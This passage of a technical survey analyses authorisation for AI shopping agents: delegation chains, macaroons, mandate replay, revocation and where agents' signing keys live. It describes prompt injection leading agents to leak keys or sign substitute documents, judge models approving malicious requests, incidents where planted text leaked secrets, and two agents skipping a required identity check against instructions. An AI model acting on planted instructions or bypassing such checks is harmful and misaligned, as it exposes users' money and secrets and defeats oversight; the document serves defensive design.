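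Unlike Oliver and Asor, Li and colleagues don't put a hash of the parent token in the child. This matters if the shopping agent uses one key for two tokens, one lasting an hour and the other a month, and writes a child under the one-hour token without giving it its own expiry time. If the shipping agent has a copy of the month-long token from an earlier job, and that token covers the same permissions, it can attach the child to that token instead, so the child lasts as long as that token does. Li and colleagues left out the hash deliberately, and their draft recommends a separate key for each token, which would prevent this.

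Liu and colleagues instead have an authorization server sign a record of every handover. They recommend, but don't require, that the delegating agent sign it too. Without the agent's signature, a dishonest server could record a delegation that the shopping agent never made. But the server can also stop and ask the buyer for approval. The draft recommends this when an agent is new to her or the task is risky, such as a payment, so she might have to approve the shipping agent during her meeting.

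Sweeney gives the server an even larger role. It stores the buyer's credentials, checks and signs each child, and makes the calls to outside services itself. Because it handles every child, it could detect that two $100 children together exceed the parent's $150 limit, although the required comparison with the parent would pass each one. The agents depend on the server being available, and everything they do is visible to it.

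When agents delegate without a server, the buyer's signature doesn't show that she approved the shipping agent, which she may never have heard of. Li and colleagues therefore forbid an agent from presenting its token as her approval of a particular delegate. They also say the original approval screen should make clear that the agent can authorise others without asking her again.

### Macaroons and UCAN

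The macaroon, a token design from 2014, lets a holder narrow a token without any signature. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short check value, which nobody can compute without the key. The service that issues the macaroon picks a secret *k* and an identifier *id*, and restrictions are then added one at a time:

*t*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*t*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*t*<sub>0</sub>, "at most $150")

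*t*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*t*<sub>1</sub>, "at most $60, couriers only")

The shopping agent receives *id*, the first restriction and *t*<sub>1</sub>. It computes *t*<sub>2</sub> itself and gives the shipping agent *id*, both restrictions and *t*<sub>2</sub>, but not *t*<sub>1</sub>. The shipping agent can add a third restriction in the same way. It would need *t*<sub>1</sub> to remove the second one, and it has no practical way to compute *t*<sub>1</sub> from *t*<sub>2</sub>. Adding "at most $200" wouldn't help either, because the service tests the payment against every restriction.

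The service checks the macaroon by recomputing the values from *k*. As Asor notes, every verifier therefore needs the secret that creates new tokens. This is acceptable when a single service checks its own tokens. In the shoe purchase, however, the merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor would all need *k*, and any of them could create a token without a limit in the buyer's name.

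A basic macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief who copies the shipping agent's version can spend the $60. Niyikiza says macaroons provide attenuation but not proof of possession. If the token is bound to a key, the thief also needs the shipping agent's private key to use it or to create a further child token. The signatures also show which key passed the authority on, which a basic macaroon can't show because anyone holding it could have added a restriction.

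One advantage of a macaroon is that the shipping agent never receives the broader token. In a chain of signatures, it receives the buyer's whole $150 mandate along with its own child mandate. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what in Niyikiza's draft stops the last agent from replaying the original token to an agent further up the chain. Key binding stops this only if every recipient, whether an agent or a payment company, demands a signature from the key named in the token. The shipping agent could then present the $150 mandate without the child, but it couldn't produce the shopping agent's signature.

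Biscuit, a successor to macaroons, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a verifier can check a token without being able to create one. Its rules are written in a logic language, and every verifier needs software to evaluate them.

UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) also uses public-key signatures. Each participant has a DID and signs a delegation to the next participant's DID, so a verifier can check the chain with public keys alone. Sweeney borrows UCAN's rule that authority can only narrow, but has a server enforce it.

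| Design | Who authorises the next agent | What a verifier needs | Can a thief use a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver | The current holder signs | The first issuer's public key | No, if the last token is key-bound |
| Li and colleagues, Niyikiza | The current holder signs | The first issuer's public key | No |
| Liu and colleagues | A server signs, and the agent should too | The server's public key | Yes, unless the server binds the token to a key |
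| Sweeney | A server signs | The server does the checking | No |
| Macaroon | The current holder computes an HMAC | The issuer's secret key | Yes |
| UCAN | The current holder signs | The participants' public keys | No |

### Forbidding further delegation

The buyer may not want her agent to involve other agents at all. Li and colleagues include a field in the first token, `max_delegation_depth`, that sets how many further handovers are allowed. If a token permits *m* handovers, its child may permit at most *m* − 1. A token with a value of 0 still works for purchases, but its holder can't write a valid child. With a value of 1, the shopping agent could appoint the shipping agent, which couldn't appoint anyone else.

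The server must also get the buyer's consent to delegation, and can't infer it from her consent to the purchase. If the agent asks for a depth of 2 and she refuses, the server has to reject the request rather than assume she would have accepted a depth of 1.

Asor also uses a number, but it limits how many tokens the chain can contain, including the first. A limit of 1 therefore forbids delegation in Asor's design but allows one handover in the design by Li and colleagues. A developer who moved from one format to the other and kept the same number would change what the buyer had agreed to. Liu and colleagues add a finer control by letting a server mark particular permissions as non-delegatable. The shopping agent could then pass on the right to pay for shipping but not the right to buy shoes.

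Oliver says that an issuer or holder may put limits on delegation in a visible field, but doesn't define that field. The buyer can't leave out `cnf` to prevent delegation, because the agent needs the key named there to sign the closed mandate. The same key can sign another open mandate for a second agent, so a verifier would need an explicit rule, such as a maximum number of open mandates per chain.

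Even an explicit ban on delegation only prevents the agent from creating a valid child mandate. The shopping agent could still share its private key, or sign whatever orders the shipping agent sends it, and the merchant would see nothing unusual.

### What a longer chain costs

Liu and colleagues estimate that each handover adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token. The draft recommends a maximum of five handovers, which would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Agents often send tokens in the header of a web request, which many proxy servers limit to 8 kilobytes by default. A server could instead store the chain of handovers and put only a link to it in the token, but the verifier would then have to fetch the chain.

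Every handover also adds a signature to verify and a set of limits to compare. In Li and colleagues' design, a chain with *n* handovers has *n* + 2 signatures, one for each of its *n* + 1 tokens and one for the final proof of possession. The shipping payment has three signatures and a chain with five handovers has seven, which is little work for a server. But an attacker could overload the server by sending chains with thousands of tokens, so verifiers must limit a chain's length and size, and should reject oversized chains before checking any signatures.

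Loss of privacy may be the larger drawback for the buyer. A verifier can't check that 60 ≤ 150 without seeing the 150, so any courier that checks the chain itself learns how much she was willing to spend overall, and may also learn where she bought her shoes. With Oliver's format, the shipping agent can withhold the shoe shop's name if the buyer's mandate makes that entry hideable and the child is linked through `issuer_jwt_hash`, but the spending limit has to stay visible.

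The chain also shows which agents worked together, and companies can link purchases when the same key appears in several chains. Karp (2026), writing on a W3C mailing list, suggests giving each agent an opaque identifier. Each agent would know whom it had appointed, so people could trace responsibility one step at a time without revealing every agent's identity to the merchant. Karp also warns that revoking a delegation in the middle of a chain takes more information than a verifier needs to approve a request.

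## Replay, repeated spending and revocation

The agent the buyer named can use her $150 mandate to pay for two pairs of shoes, even when the mandate is unaltered and correctly signed. Two $100 child mandates caused similar overspending, but a single agent can also overspend with a single mandate.

In a replay attack, an outsider copies a closed mandate that the agent has already presented and sends it again. The nonce, audience and expiry time prevent this. The agent can also reuse the open mandate by signing a new closed one, which a verifier can prevent only if it keeps a record of earlier purchases under the open mandate.

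### Replaying a captured presentation

Copies of mandates can turn up in debug logs and traces, the records that companies keep to find faults in their software (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*). If a thief finds a log containing the chain that the buyer's agent sent to the credential provider for the $140 order, he can't alter the chain, but he can resend it to request a second payment token.

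The credential provider rejects the copy because its nonce belongs to an earlier request. Another payment company would reject it because the audience field names a different recipient.

A verifier could save a message by letting the agent choose the nonce, but it would then have to store every nonce it had accepted, because a replayed mandate is identical to the original. Expiry keeps this list short. If the verifier rejects closed mandates more than 60 seconds old, it can delete each nonce soon after its mandate reaches that age. AP2 makes a closed mandate's own expiry time optional, so the verifier may have to set an age limit based on the signing time.

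Even a successful replay would probably do limited harm. The closed mandate contains the hash of one order at one shop, so the thief couldn't spend the money elsewhere, and the likely result is a second charge for the same shoes.

### A second purchase by the agent

These defences don't work against the agent itself, because it can produce a new presentation at any time. It requests a new nonce, names the right audience and signs before the hour is up. It might do this because planted text has steered it, or because the first shop was slow to reply and it tried another.

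AP2's amount limit applies to each payment separately. If a verifier checks only the current presentation and the time, those checks won't prevent a second $150 payment after the first. With *n* purchases in the hour, the buyer could lose up to *n* × $150.

To enforce a total *B*, a verifier must know *s*, the amount already spent under the open mandate. It accepts a new payment *x* only if

*s* + *x* ≤ *B*

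and then adds *x* to *s*. For a mandate that allows one purchase, the record only has to show whether the agent has used it.

### One mandate at two shops

Suppose the buyer had named two shops, Example Shoes and Trail Shop, and each charges exactly $150 including delivery. The agent fills a basket at each shop and signs closed mandates for both orders at the same moment.

Each shop receives a valid Checkout Mandate for one pair of the right shoes. Neither shop can see the other's order, and the agent can hide that the buyer named a second shop. The shops may also use different payment processors. The credential provider can more easily notice the duplicate purchase, because it receives both requests for a payment token.

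| Step | Provider keeps no record | Provider keeps a record |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the Example Shoes order | Token for $150 | Token for $150, mandate marked as used |
| Request for the Trail Shop order | Token for $150 | Refused |
| Most the buyer can pay | $300 | $150 |

The provider must check and update the record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two of its servers could each look up the mandate, find it unused and issue a token before either had recorded the purchase.

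The provider also needs a reliable way to recognise the mandate. The `sd_hash` in the closed mandate is unsuitable because it covers the entries the agent reveals. The agent reveals Example Shoes in one request and Trail Shop in the other, so the two hashes differ. In AP2's samples, the signed text also contains a hash of the open Payment Mandate itself. That hash stays the same whichever shop the agent reveals, so the provider can use it to look up the mandate.

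A simple "used" mark can block an honest agent. In AP2's example, the provider issues the token before the merchant checks the order. If Example Shoes has just sold its last pair, the record shows the mandate as used although the buyer has bought nothing. AP2 lets the provider cancel an earlier token, so the provider could cancel this one and issue another for Trail Shop. If only one token works at a time, and the provider issues no more after a successful charge, the buyer still pays at most $150.

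The protection fails if the agent can use two credential providers, such as two wallets with different cards, because each provider sees only one request. The buyer can prevent this by allowing only one card in the open mandate. But if both wallets hold that card, the card network is the first company to see both payments, so it would have to keep the record.

AP2 version 0.2 permits credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates, but it doesn't require them to. A provider could therefore follow the specification and still let the agent spend $300.

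### Runtime verification for version 0.1

Lan and colleagues at eBay published their analysis in February 2026, before version 0.2. They found that the protocol didn't require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used. It also didn't strictly tie a mandate to its merchant at the time of payment. An attacker could therefore redirect a valid mandate to another merchant, for example through a payment processor that both merchants used.

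Their solution is a gateway that checks every request before it reaches a merchant or a payment company. The gateway verifies the mandate's signature and age, then computes a hash of the circumstances in which the agent is using it:

*h* = SHA-256(*task*, *agent*, *merchant*, *scope*)

The gateway compares *h* with a hash in the signed mandate, so a mandate for Example Shoes fails at Trail Shop. Finally, it tries to add the mandate's nonce to a shared register in a single indivisible operation, which fails if the nonce is already there. The gateway rejects the request if any check fails.

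The researchers tested four versions of the gateway on simulated attacks. The basic version, which checked only signatures and expiry, stopped none of them, and the full version stopped them all. With only the register, the gateway caught repeated use at the same merchant but not redirection to another, because an attacker who redirects a mandate before its first use presents an unused nonce. With only the context hash, the gateway caught redirection but not repeated use.

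The perfect score is weak evidence about real attacks, since the simulated attacks exploited exactly the gaps left by the basic version's missing checks. But comparing the partial versions shows that neither check can replace the other.

At 10,000 simulated transactions per second, verification averaged about 3.8 milliseconds. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) cites the same figure. In a separate breakdown, Lan and colleagues give a total of 3.72 milliseconds: 2.51 for the signature, 0.20 for the context hash and 1.01 for the register. Any AP2 verifier has to check signatures anyway, so the context hash and register checks add about 1.2 milliseconds.

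The memory estimate is less convincing. The register peaked at about 12 megabytes, even when it kept nonces for 300 seconds, and the researchers concluded that its size depends on peak traffic rather than on the total number of transactions. However, each run lasted only 10 seconds, so the register never held more than about 100,000 nonces. If memory grows in proportion, a 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes under sustained traffic at the same rate. Keeping each entry for the full hour of the buyer's mandate would take more than 4 gigabytes, which would still be manageable for a large payment company.

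The gateway would have to change to handle version 0.2 purchases made in the buyer's absence. In the design by Lan and colleagues, the user's side signs a mandate that includes the nonce, so using the mandate twice repeats the nonce. Under version 0.2, the agent signs a new closed mandate with a new nonce for each purchase, so the register would also have to record the open mandate.

### What version 0.2 changed

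Version 0.2 of AP2 now requires the hash links that tie a closed mandate to one open mandate and one signed checkout. Someone who steals the closed mandate therefore can't attach the payment to another order.

AP2 version 0.2 relies mainly on the agent to follow the rule against repeated use of an open mandate. The agent must not present the mandate again until it receives a receipt showing that the verifier rejected the previous attempt. The security notes assign this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model. This may be a mistake, because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker.

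In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues scored the danger of mandate replay under version 0.2. This covers both replaying a closed mandate and using one open mandate for several purchases. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave it 6.3 for a single shopping agent and 6.7 for one made up of several cooperating agents, both in the medium band.

The scoring method averages two numbers and multiplies the result by 0.97, because the attacks are demonstrations and not attacks seen in production:

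*score* = 0.97 × (*b* + *a*) / 2

Here *b* is a conventional measure of a software flaw's severity, which is 8.9 in both cases, and *a* is the sum of ten factors specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

| | *b* | *a* | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.26 | 6.3 |
| Several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.74 | 6.7 |

Only the factor for interaction between agents changes, from 0 to 1. A single agent reuses the mandate in sequence, while several agents can use it at the same time. The gap of 0.4 comes from this scoring decision and doesn't measure how much more often such attacks succeed. The scores also assume no added defences, so they don't apply to a credential provider that keeps a proper record.

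### Receipts and the agent's own record

After a purchase, the payment processor and the merchant each sign a receipt. The receipt for the buyer's $140 payment could look like this:

```
{
  "status": "Success",
  "iss": "https://processor.example",     // who signed the receipt
  "iat": 1777344165,                      // time of the receipt
  "reference": "kP3vYw8d…",               // hash of the closed mandate
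  "payment_id": "pay_81f2"
}
```

Under AP2, the payment receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and any card network involved. The merchant's checkout receipt goes only to the agent. A credential provider can therefore use payment receipts to update its record, but it may not learn about an order that the merchant refused before attempting a charge.

The agent stores a successful receipt with the two mandates it belongs to. According to AP2, the agent then "reduces the scope of the open mandate", often so far that it can't present the mandate again. But the signed mandate doesn't change, so the agent can only make a note not to reuse it. Another verifier would still receive the original $150 mandate, without the note. A malfunctioning agent might ignore the note, and an agent restored from an old backup might have lost it.

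An agent's past receipts can't rule out repeated spending. A receipt proves that a purchase took place, but an agent that shows none may have bought nothing or may be hiding its receipts. A complete record has to come from a company that every payment passes through.

Receipts help an agent whose signing code works properly, because that code can refuse to sign a second closed mandate until it receives a rejection. AP2 requires developers to protect receipts from the language model, which could otherwise change a success into an error and request another signature.

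An honest agent may send the same closed mandate twice if the credential provider approves the order but its reply gets lost. If the provider returns an error receipt for the repeat, the agent may conclude that the purchase failed and order from another shop. The provider should instead return the original result. It can recognise an exact repeat by the closed mandate's hash, which is also the `reference` in the receipt.

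Aviv and colleagues also point out that AP2 doesn't tie a receipt to the period in which the mandate was valid, so someone could use an old receipt to settle a payment whose authorisation had lapsed.

### Budgets and monthly payments

Some mandates should allow repeated use. If the buyer wants new running socks every month for a year, for no more than $150 in total, she can add two constraints to her open Payment Mandate. `payment.agent_recurrence` sets how often the agent may pay and can cap the number of payments. `payment.budget` limits the total amount.

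For these constraints, AP2 does require the verifier to keep a record of when the agent last paid, how many payments it has made and how much it has spent. The verifier checks the budget with the same comparison as above, *s* + *x* ≤ *B*, and updates the total after each approval.

AP2 doesn't specify which company should hold the shared total. If two credential providers each kept their own total, the agent could spend $150 through each. To prevent this, the providers would have to share a record, or the buyer would have to restrict the mandate to a card that only one of them can supply.

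The definitions are also ambiguous in ways that could lead to expensive mistakes. A recurrence limit of 12 passes if it is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but it is unclear whether that count includes the payment under review. If it doesn't, the verifier will allow a thirteenth payment. The budget has no stated unit either, so its example of `1000.00` could be read as dollars or cents, as with the amount limit.

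Software may also lack the record of earlier payments it needs to enforce a limit. Farigate, a vendor whose gateway checks agents' payment mandates, states in its documentation that the gateway records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. A buyer who saw "$150 in total" on her approval screen would have no way to know that the gateway doesn't enforce that total.

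Mandates can include a recurrence constraint, which suggests that a mandate without one is good for a single purchase. Aviv and colleagues make this an explicit security requirement, allowing several purchases under an open mandate only if its recurrence and budget limits permit them. AP2 would be safer if it placed the same requirement on credential providers.

### Cancelling a mandate

Twenty minutes after approving the shoe mandate, the buyer decides she doesn't want the shoes. If the agent hasn't ordered them yet, she can tell it to delete the mandate, but this works only if the agent obeys. If planted text has steered the agent, or somebody else controls its key, the verifiers have to learn that she has withdrawn her permission.

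She can't easily tell them all, partly because she may not know which companies her agent will contact. Oliver suggests short expiry times and tight limits on use to reduce the problem.

With the one-hour mandate, she doesn't have to notify anyone, but the agent can still buy the shoes during the remaining 40 minutes. A ten-minute mandate would reduce the risk, but the agent might need several approvals to finish its search. A short expiry wouldn't work for a year of monthly payments unless the trusted surface regularly asked her to renew the mandate.

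A status list cancels long-lived mandates faster. A company publishes a list with one bit for each mandate, and each mandate includes its position in the list. To cancel a mandate, the company changes its bit from 0 to 1. A list for a million mandates takes up only 125 kilobytes before compression, so verifiers can download and store the whole list. If they refresh their copies every ten minutes, a cancelled mandate may still work for up to ten minutes. The buyer's bank, wallet company or agent provider would have to publish the list for her.

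With an online check, the verifier queries a server about this particular mandate just before accepting it. Cancellation can take effect immediately, but the server's operator learns when and possibly where the buyer is shopping. If the server is down, the verifier must either turn away honest customers or risk accepting a cancelled mandate.

| Method | Delay after the buyer cancels | What it requires | Main drawback |
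|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Up to the remaining lifetime | An accurate clock | Frequent approvals for long tasks |
| Status list | Until the verifier updates its copy | A company to publish the list | Old copies miss recent cancellations |
| Online check | Almost none | A server that is always available | The server can track purchases |

AP2 mandates can include any field of the underlying credential format, including an optional `status` field that can point to a status list. But AP2's own verification steps don't mention cancellation, so a mandate could correctly point to a status list that some merchants never check.

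A simpler way to cancel a payment is to use the credential provider's record. The buyer's wallet could send the provider the open mandate's hash and ask it to mark the mandate as used. The agent's next request would then fail as a second purchase would, even if the merchant didn't know about the cancellation. The provider would also have to cancel any unused payment token, because the merchant might already hold one. Wallets and providers would need to agree on a message for this request, which AP2 doesn't define. The method works best when the mandate allows only one card.

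A mandate can be stopped by revoking a credential or key it depends on, but this affects other mandates too. The bank could revoke the credential that vouches for the buyer's device key, which would affect every mandate she had signed under it, including the one for her monthly socks. If the mandate named the agent by a DID, whoever controls the DID document could remove the agent's key, but this would disable every mandate that depended on that key. Neither step would reverse a purchase the agent had already completed, so the buyer would have to return the shoes under the shop's normal policy.

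## Keeping both private keys out of the wrong hands

A buyer who suspects her agent can cancel its mandate, but she may not notice that a private key has been stolen, because the thief's signatures look exactly like the real ones. The mandate scheme relies on two private keys, the principal's and the agent's, and losing one does far more damage than losing the other.

Anyone who can use the principal's key can write new mandates with any limits. A thief with only the agent key can close just the mandates that name it, and needs a copy of them to do so. In practice the copy is easy to get, because the agent's software needs both the key and the mandates to make a purchase and will often store them together. A thief who took both from the shoe buyer's agent could order the shoes from Example Shoes, for at most $150 per order, until the mandate expired at the end of the hour. If her year-long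 mandate for running socks named the same key, the thief could use that too. If a provider put one agent key in thousands of customers' mandates, the theft of that key would expose all of them, so a new key for each mandate is safer.

### The principal's key

When the buyer signs with her own phone, the phone can keep the key in secure hardware and require a fingerprint for each use. When the agent's provider signs for her, AP2 forbids the agent to access the signing key or to use it without the trusted surface.

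A developer could easily break the second half of this rule by accident. Suppose the provider's server signs a mandate whenever the approval screen sends it a request. If the server accepts the same request from the agent's code, the agent can obtain a signed $1,500 mandate without seeing the key. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, avoid this in their system by dividing its commands into two groups. The agent can list keys and request signatures, but only the human operator's program can set which document the agent may sign or approve a pending request. A provider could apply the same division to its approval screen.

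An agent that operates the buyer's whole computer might itself click "approve" on the trusted surface. Requiring a fingerprint or face check instead of a button click prevents this.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter protection for secrets that a server holds on a user's behalf. The server, called a custodian, stores the secret encrypted. For each operation, the user's device signs a hash of that operation together with a fresh value, and sends the key that unlocks the secret. Someone who copies the custodian's disk between approvals therefore gets nothing usable. But the secret sits in memory while the custodian is using it, and *SUDP* relies on secure hardware to protect it there. A provider could protect a separate signing key for each customer this way. The method doesn't suit the agent key, because the buyer would have to approve every signature during her meeting.

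### Where the agent key can live

AP2 has the shopping agent sign closed mandates with its agent key but sets no rule on where to keep that key. The mandate contains only the public half, so a merchant can't tell whether the private half is in a text file or in a tamper-resistant chip, where it would be much harder to steal.

| Location of the agent key | Malicious text | Malicious code on the same machine | Compromised administrator |
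|---|---|---|---|
| Within the model's reach | Can make the agent send out the key | Can copy the key | Can copy the key |
| Separate software process | Can make the agent request signatures | Can request signatures, and can copy the key if the separation is weak | Can copy the key |
| Hardware chip | Can make the agent request signatures | Can request signatures if the chip or signer accepts its requests | Can request signatures but not copy the key |
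| Attested enclave containing the agent and its signer | Can make the agent request signatures | Can't read the key, but may influence what the agent reads | Can't read the key or swap the code unnoticed, but can feed the agent false data or switch it off |

Many agents keep their keys in ordinary files, environment variables or program memory. An attacker may not need to break in to get them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes attackers who coax an agent into pasting its configuration by pretending to help it fix a fault. Sambrook and Sovio report that instructions planted in an email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent add-ons, known as skills, that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 (about 3%).

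If a separate process holds the key, the model sends it signing requests and never sees the key, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. Protection against malicious code depends on the operating system. If the signer and the malware run under the same user account, the malware may be able to read the signer's files or memory. Running the signer under a separate account helps, but an administrator can read the files and memory of both accounts. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* also suggests splitting the key among several machines that sign jointly, so a thief who takes over one machine doesn't obtain the whole key.

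A hardware chip such as a TPM, the security chip in many computers, generates the private key internally and never releases it. To get a signature, software sends the chip the data and a reference number for the key. An administrator can misuse the key while in control of the machine but can't copy it, so the misuse stops when the owner regains control. A thief with a copy could keep using it from anywhere until the mandate expired.

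An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose memory the operating system can't read. In a process called attestation, the processor can sign a measurement, usually a hash, of the code loaded into the enclave, so that an outsider can check what is running there. In the cloud version of Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, an agent gets its key only if the measurement matches an expected value, so a tampered copy gets none. Otsuka and colleagues describe enclaves as secure even against the hardware's owner. That claim may be too strong, since an owner can open the machine, and the analyses by Ganesan and by Sambrook and Sovio both exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

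Malicious text can't make the model leak a key it can't access, but it can still get the agent to request a signature, wherever the key is stored. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so whoever builds the signer should expect it to receive bad requests.

### Why a hidden key can still sign the wrong thing

Sambrook and Sovio measured how often this happens. They gave agents documents to sign and planted instructions in the material the agents read. In one set of trials, the agents signed through a keystore that never released the key, with every other check switched off. They still followed the planted instructions and signed a substitute document in 16 of 72 trials (22.2%). In another 36 trials, the planted instructions were to sign a document before starting the main task, and the agents did so twice.

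In another 36 trials, the researchers put the private key in an ordinary file and tried to make the agent read it out, and they succeeded 8 times. With the keystore, there was no such file to read. When the researchers switched on their full set of checks, none of the 144 attacks succeeded.

These rates are a poor guide to how often deployed agents would fail. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, and their totals exclude a fourth model that complied with only one attack in 48. Including it would lower the overall unprotected rate from 18% to 14%. They ran the experiments mainly on a software imitation of a hardware keystore, and used a real TPM to confirm that the system worked with it. This hardly affects the finding about misuse, because a real chip would have signed the same requests.

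The perfect score with protection also has a simple explanation. Before the agent read anything, the operator registered a hash of the permitted document, and the signer then required

SHA-256(*requested document*) = *registered hash*

Any substitute fails this comparison, however persuasive the planted text is. The buyer could provide an equivalent hash by approving the finished order, but she isn't present when the agent key is in use.

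When nobody can name the document in advance, Sambrook and Sovio have a person approve the signature. A second language model, the judge, first checks whether the request fits the user's instructions, but this adds little protection. In one test with open-ended instructions, the judge approved all 264 signing requests, and only the rule requiring a person's approval stopped the attacks. When the user had named a contract, the judge caught a substitute called `appendix_b.txt` in all 60 trials but accepted one called `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` in all 60.

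With an open mandate, the signer can use ordinary code to refuse any order that breaks the mandate's limits. This is better than asking a judge or the buyer, but it can't stop a bad purchase within those limits.

The signer must also be the only way to use the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn that ordinary developer tools can access a security chip directly. If those tools can use the agent's key and the agent can run commands on the machine, the agent can get signatures without passing any of the signer's checks.

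### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator (November 2026) is a passkey-based login design that nobody has fully implemented yet. It keeps one key per online service in a separate signer, which runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox. Before each signature, the signer checks that the mandate permits the service and the action and hasn't expired. It then signs a record containing the service's address and fresh challenge, the mandate's hash, the requested action and a counter.

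The program that runs the agent takes the address in this record from the live network connection, as a browser does for a person's passkey, so the model can't choose it. If planted text sends the agent to a fake shop, the signer has no key for that address, and the fake shop can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept.

The record also contains an assurance level, which tells the service how well the hardware protects the key:

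- AL0 means that the key is held in software.
- AL1 means that the operating system's key store holds it without hardware isolation, or that the agent has only a cloud provider's identity for running programs.
- AL2 means that a dedicated security chip holds the key, but nothing isolates the other software on the machine.
- AL3 means that an enclave protects both the key and the agent's code, and that the hardware has measured the software running the agent.

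A service could then require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software, without interpreting each manufacturer's evidence. The levels mostly grade resistance to theft and tampering, so a manipulated agent can request a signature as easily at AL3 as at AL0.

The counter helps reveal copied keys. Suppose a thief copies a key after its 41st signature, and both he and the real agent produce a signature numbered 42. The service accepts the first to arrive. When the second arrives, the number hasn't increased, so the service revokes the credential. The thief may therefore get some actions through before the real agent signs again. The counter doesn't help with a single purchase at a shop where the key has never been used. The service could also wrongly revoke an honest agent's credential if the agent sent requests 42 and 43 together and they arrived in reverse order, unless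 the service allowed for this.

For risky actions, the mandate can require fresh human approval. The signer sends a summary of the action to the person's phone, and her passkey signs a hash of the full record, so the approval covers that action alone. Malicious code on the agent's computer can't produce this signature. If the shoe buyer had required approval for payments above $100, the $140 order would have interrupted her meeting with an approval request. An administrator who had taken over the signer could falsify the summary. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

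Malicious code without those rights might still get routine signatures. The signer accepts requests only from programs it launched, which it identifies by tracing which program started which. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, so this check is itself ordinary software. It may also let through malware that the agent starts, such as the installation script of an infected package installed by a coding agent. That script descends from a program the signer launched, so it could request signatures within the mandate.

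### Five incidents

Ganesan tests the design on paper against five incidents, drawing on reports by Invariant Labs, the Cloud Security Alliance, VentureBeat, GitGuardian and Elastic Security Labs. The incidents mostly involve coding agents and repositories, the online stores where developers keep their code. The table is based on Ganesan's summaries of those reports.

| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome with the Agent Authenticator |
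|---|---|---|
| GitHub prompt injection (2025) | A planted message in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones | Contained, because the mandate names the permitted repositories |
| Comment and Control (2026) | A crafted title on a proposed code change led several agents to leak secrets | Blocked, because the agents' environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Crafted branch names extracted tokens, and repository settings bypassed safety prompts | Contained, because the checks run outside the agent |
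| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked, because malware can't read hardware keys |
| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' packages | Blocked, because a person must approve each publication |

The outcomes are Ganesan's judgements, not test results. They are most convincing for the Nx attack and the worm, which depended on secrets that worked from any machine. In the GitHub incident, the agent itself used the token to read the private repositories. Nobody had to steal it, so a hardware key alone would have changed nothing. The narrower mandate would help only if it left out the private repositories, or at least stopped the agent from copying their contents into public ones.

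The conditions behind these incidents remain common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth.

### A language model in charge of the procedure

Protecting a key does little good if the program running the security procedure can skip a step. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues observed this problem in their 2025 prototype of agents that check each other's identities. Ordinary code handled the signatures, but language models chose the next step and passed the credentials between tools. The researchers wrote the procedure into each model's instructions and tested several OpenAI models, running each model 100 times on each of two procedures and 10 times on a third.

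Agents often failed to finish. Some forgot data they had already received and asked for it again, while others completed the identity checks and then waited indefinitely. The models also dropped or misspelled required fields when passing credentials along, which invalidated the signatures. GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time in two of the procedures but had a low success rate in the third, although the instructions were largely identical.

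Only one failure endangered security. One agent failed to prove its identity, but the two agents agreed that checking the other one was enough and issued a credential, against their instructions.

The signature checks caught the altered credentials but couldn't catch the skipped step, because the agents had agreed to do without a signature check. A single case in several hundred runs doesn't give a reliable rate, and newer models may follow such procedures better. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also caution that the results depend heavily on their setup. Their next version will handle credentials in ordinary code and leave the model to decide when to start a conversation and what to share.

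### What the key identifies

Since a mandate is bound to a key and not to a program, the agent's signature doesn't show which model, instructions or code produced the order. The provider is unlikely to replace any of these during the hour of the shoe purchase, but it may well replace all of them over a year of monthly sock purchases, while the key in the mandate stays the same.

Morrow (2026), writing on a W3C mailing list, argues that an agent's behaviour can drift through model updates, further training or the compression of its working text, without any change to its credentials. Morrow gives no measurements. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that current methods authenticate the container and not its content.

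Several proposals try to tie a credential to the software as well as the key. The most established approach checks the code before releasing a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, which gives a running program a short-lived credential only after checking properties such as the hash of its software package. Enclave attestation provides stronger evidence because the processor signs the measurement of the code.

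Either method shows only that the code has a known hash, and somebody still has to decide whether that code is safe. *πCreds* (2026) points out that outsiders can judge its safety only if the code is public, which companies with proprietary agents won't accept. It suggests having a trusted language model examine the private code and issue a credential about its properties. Merchants would then depend on the model's judgement, and a dishonest developer could put text in the code to mislead the model.

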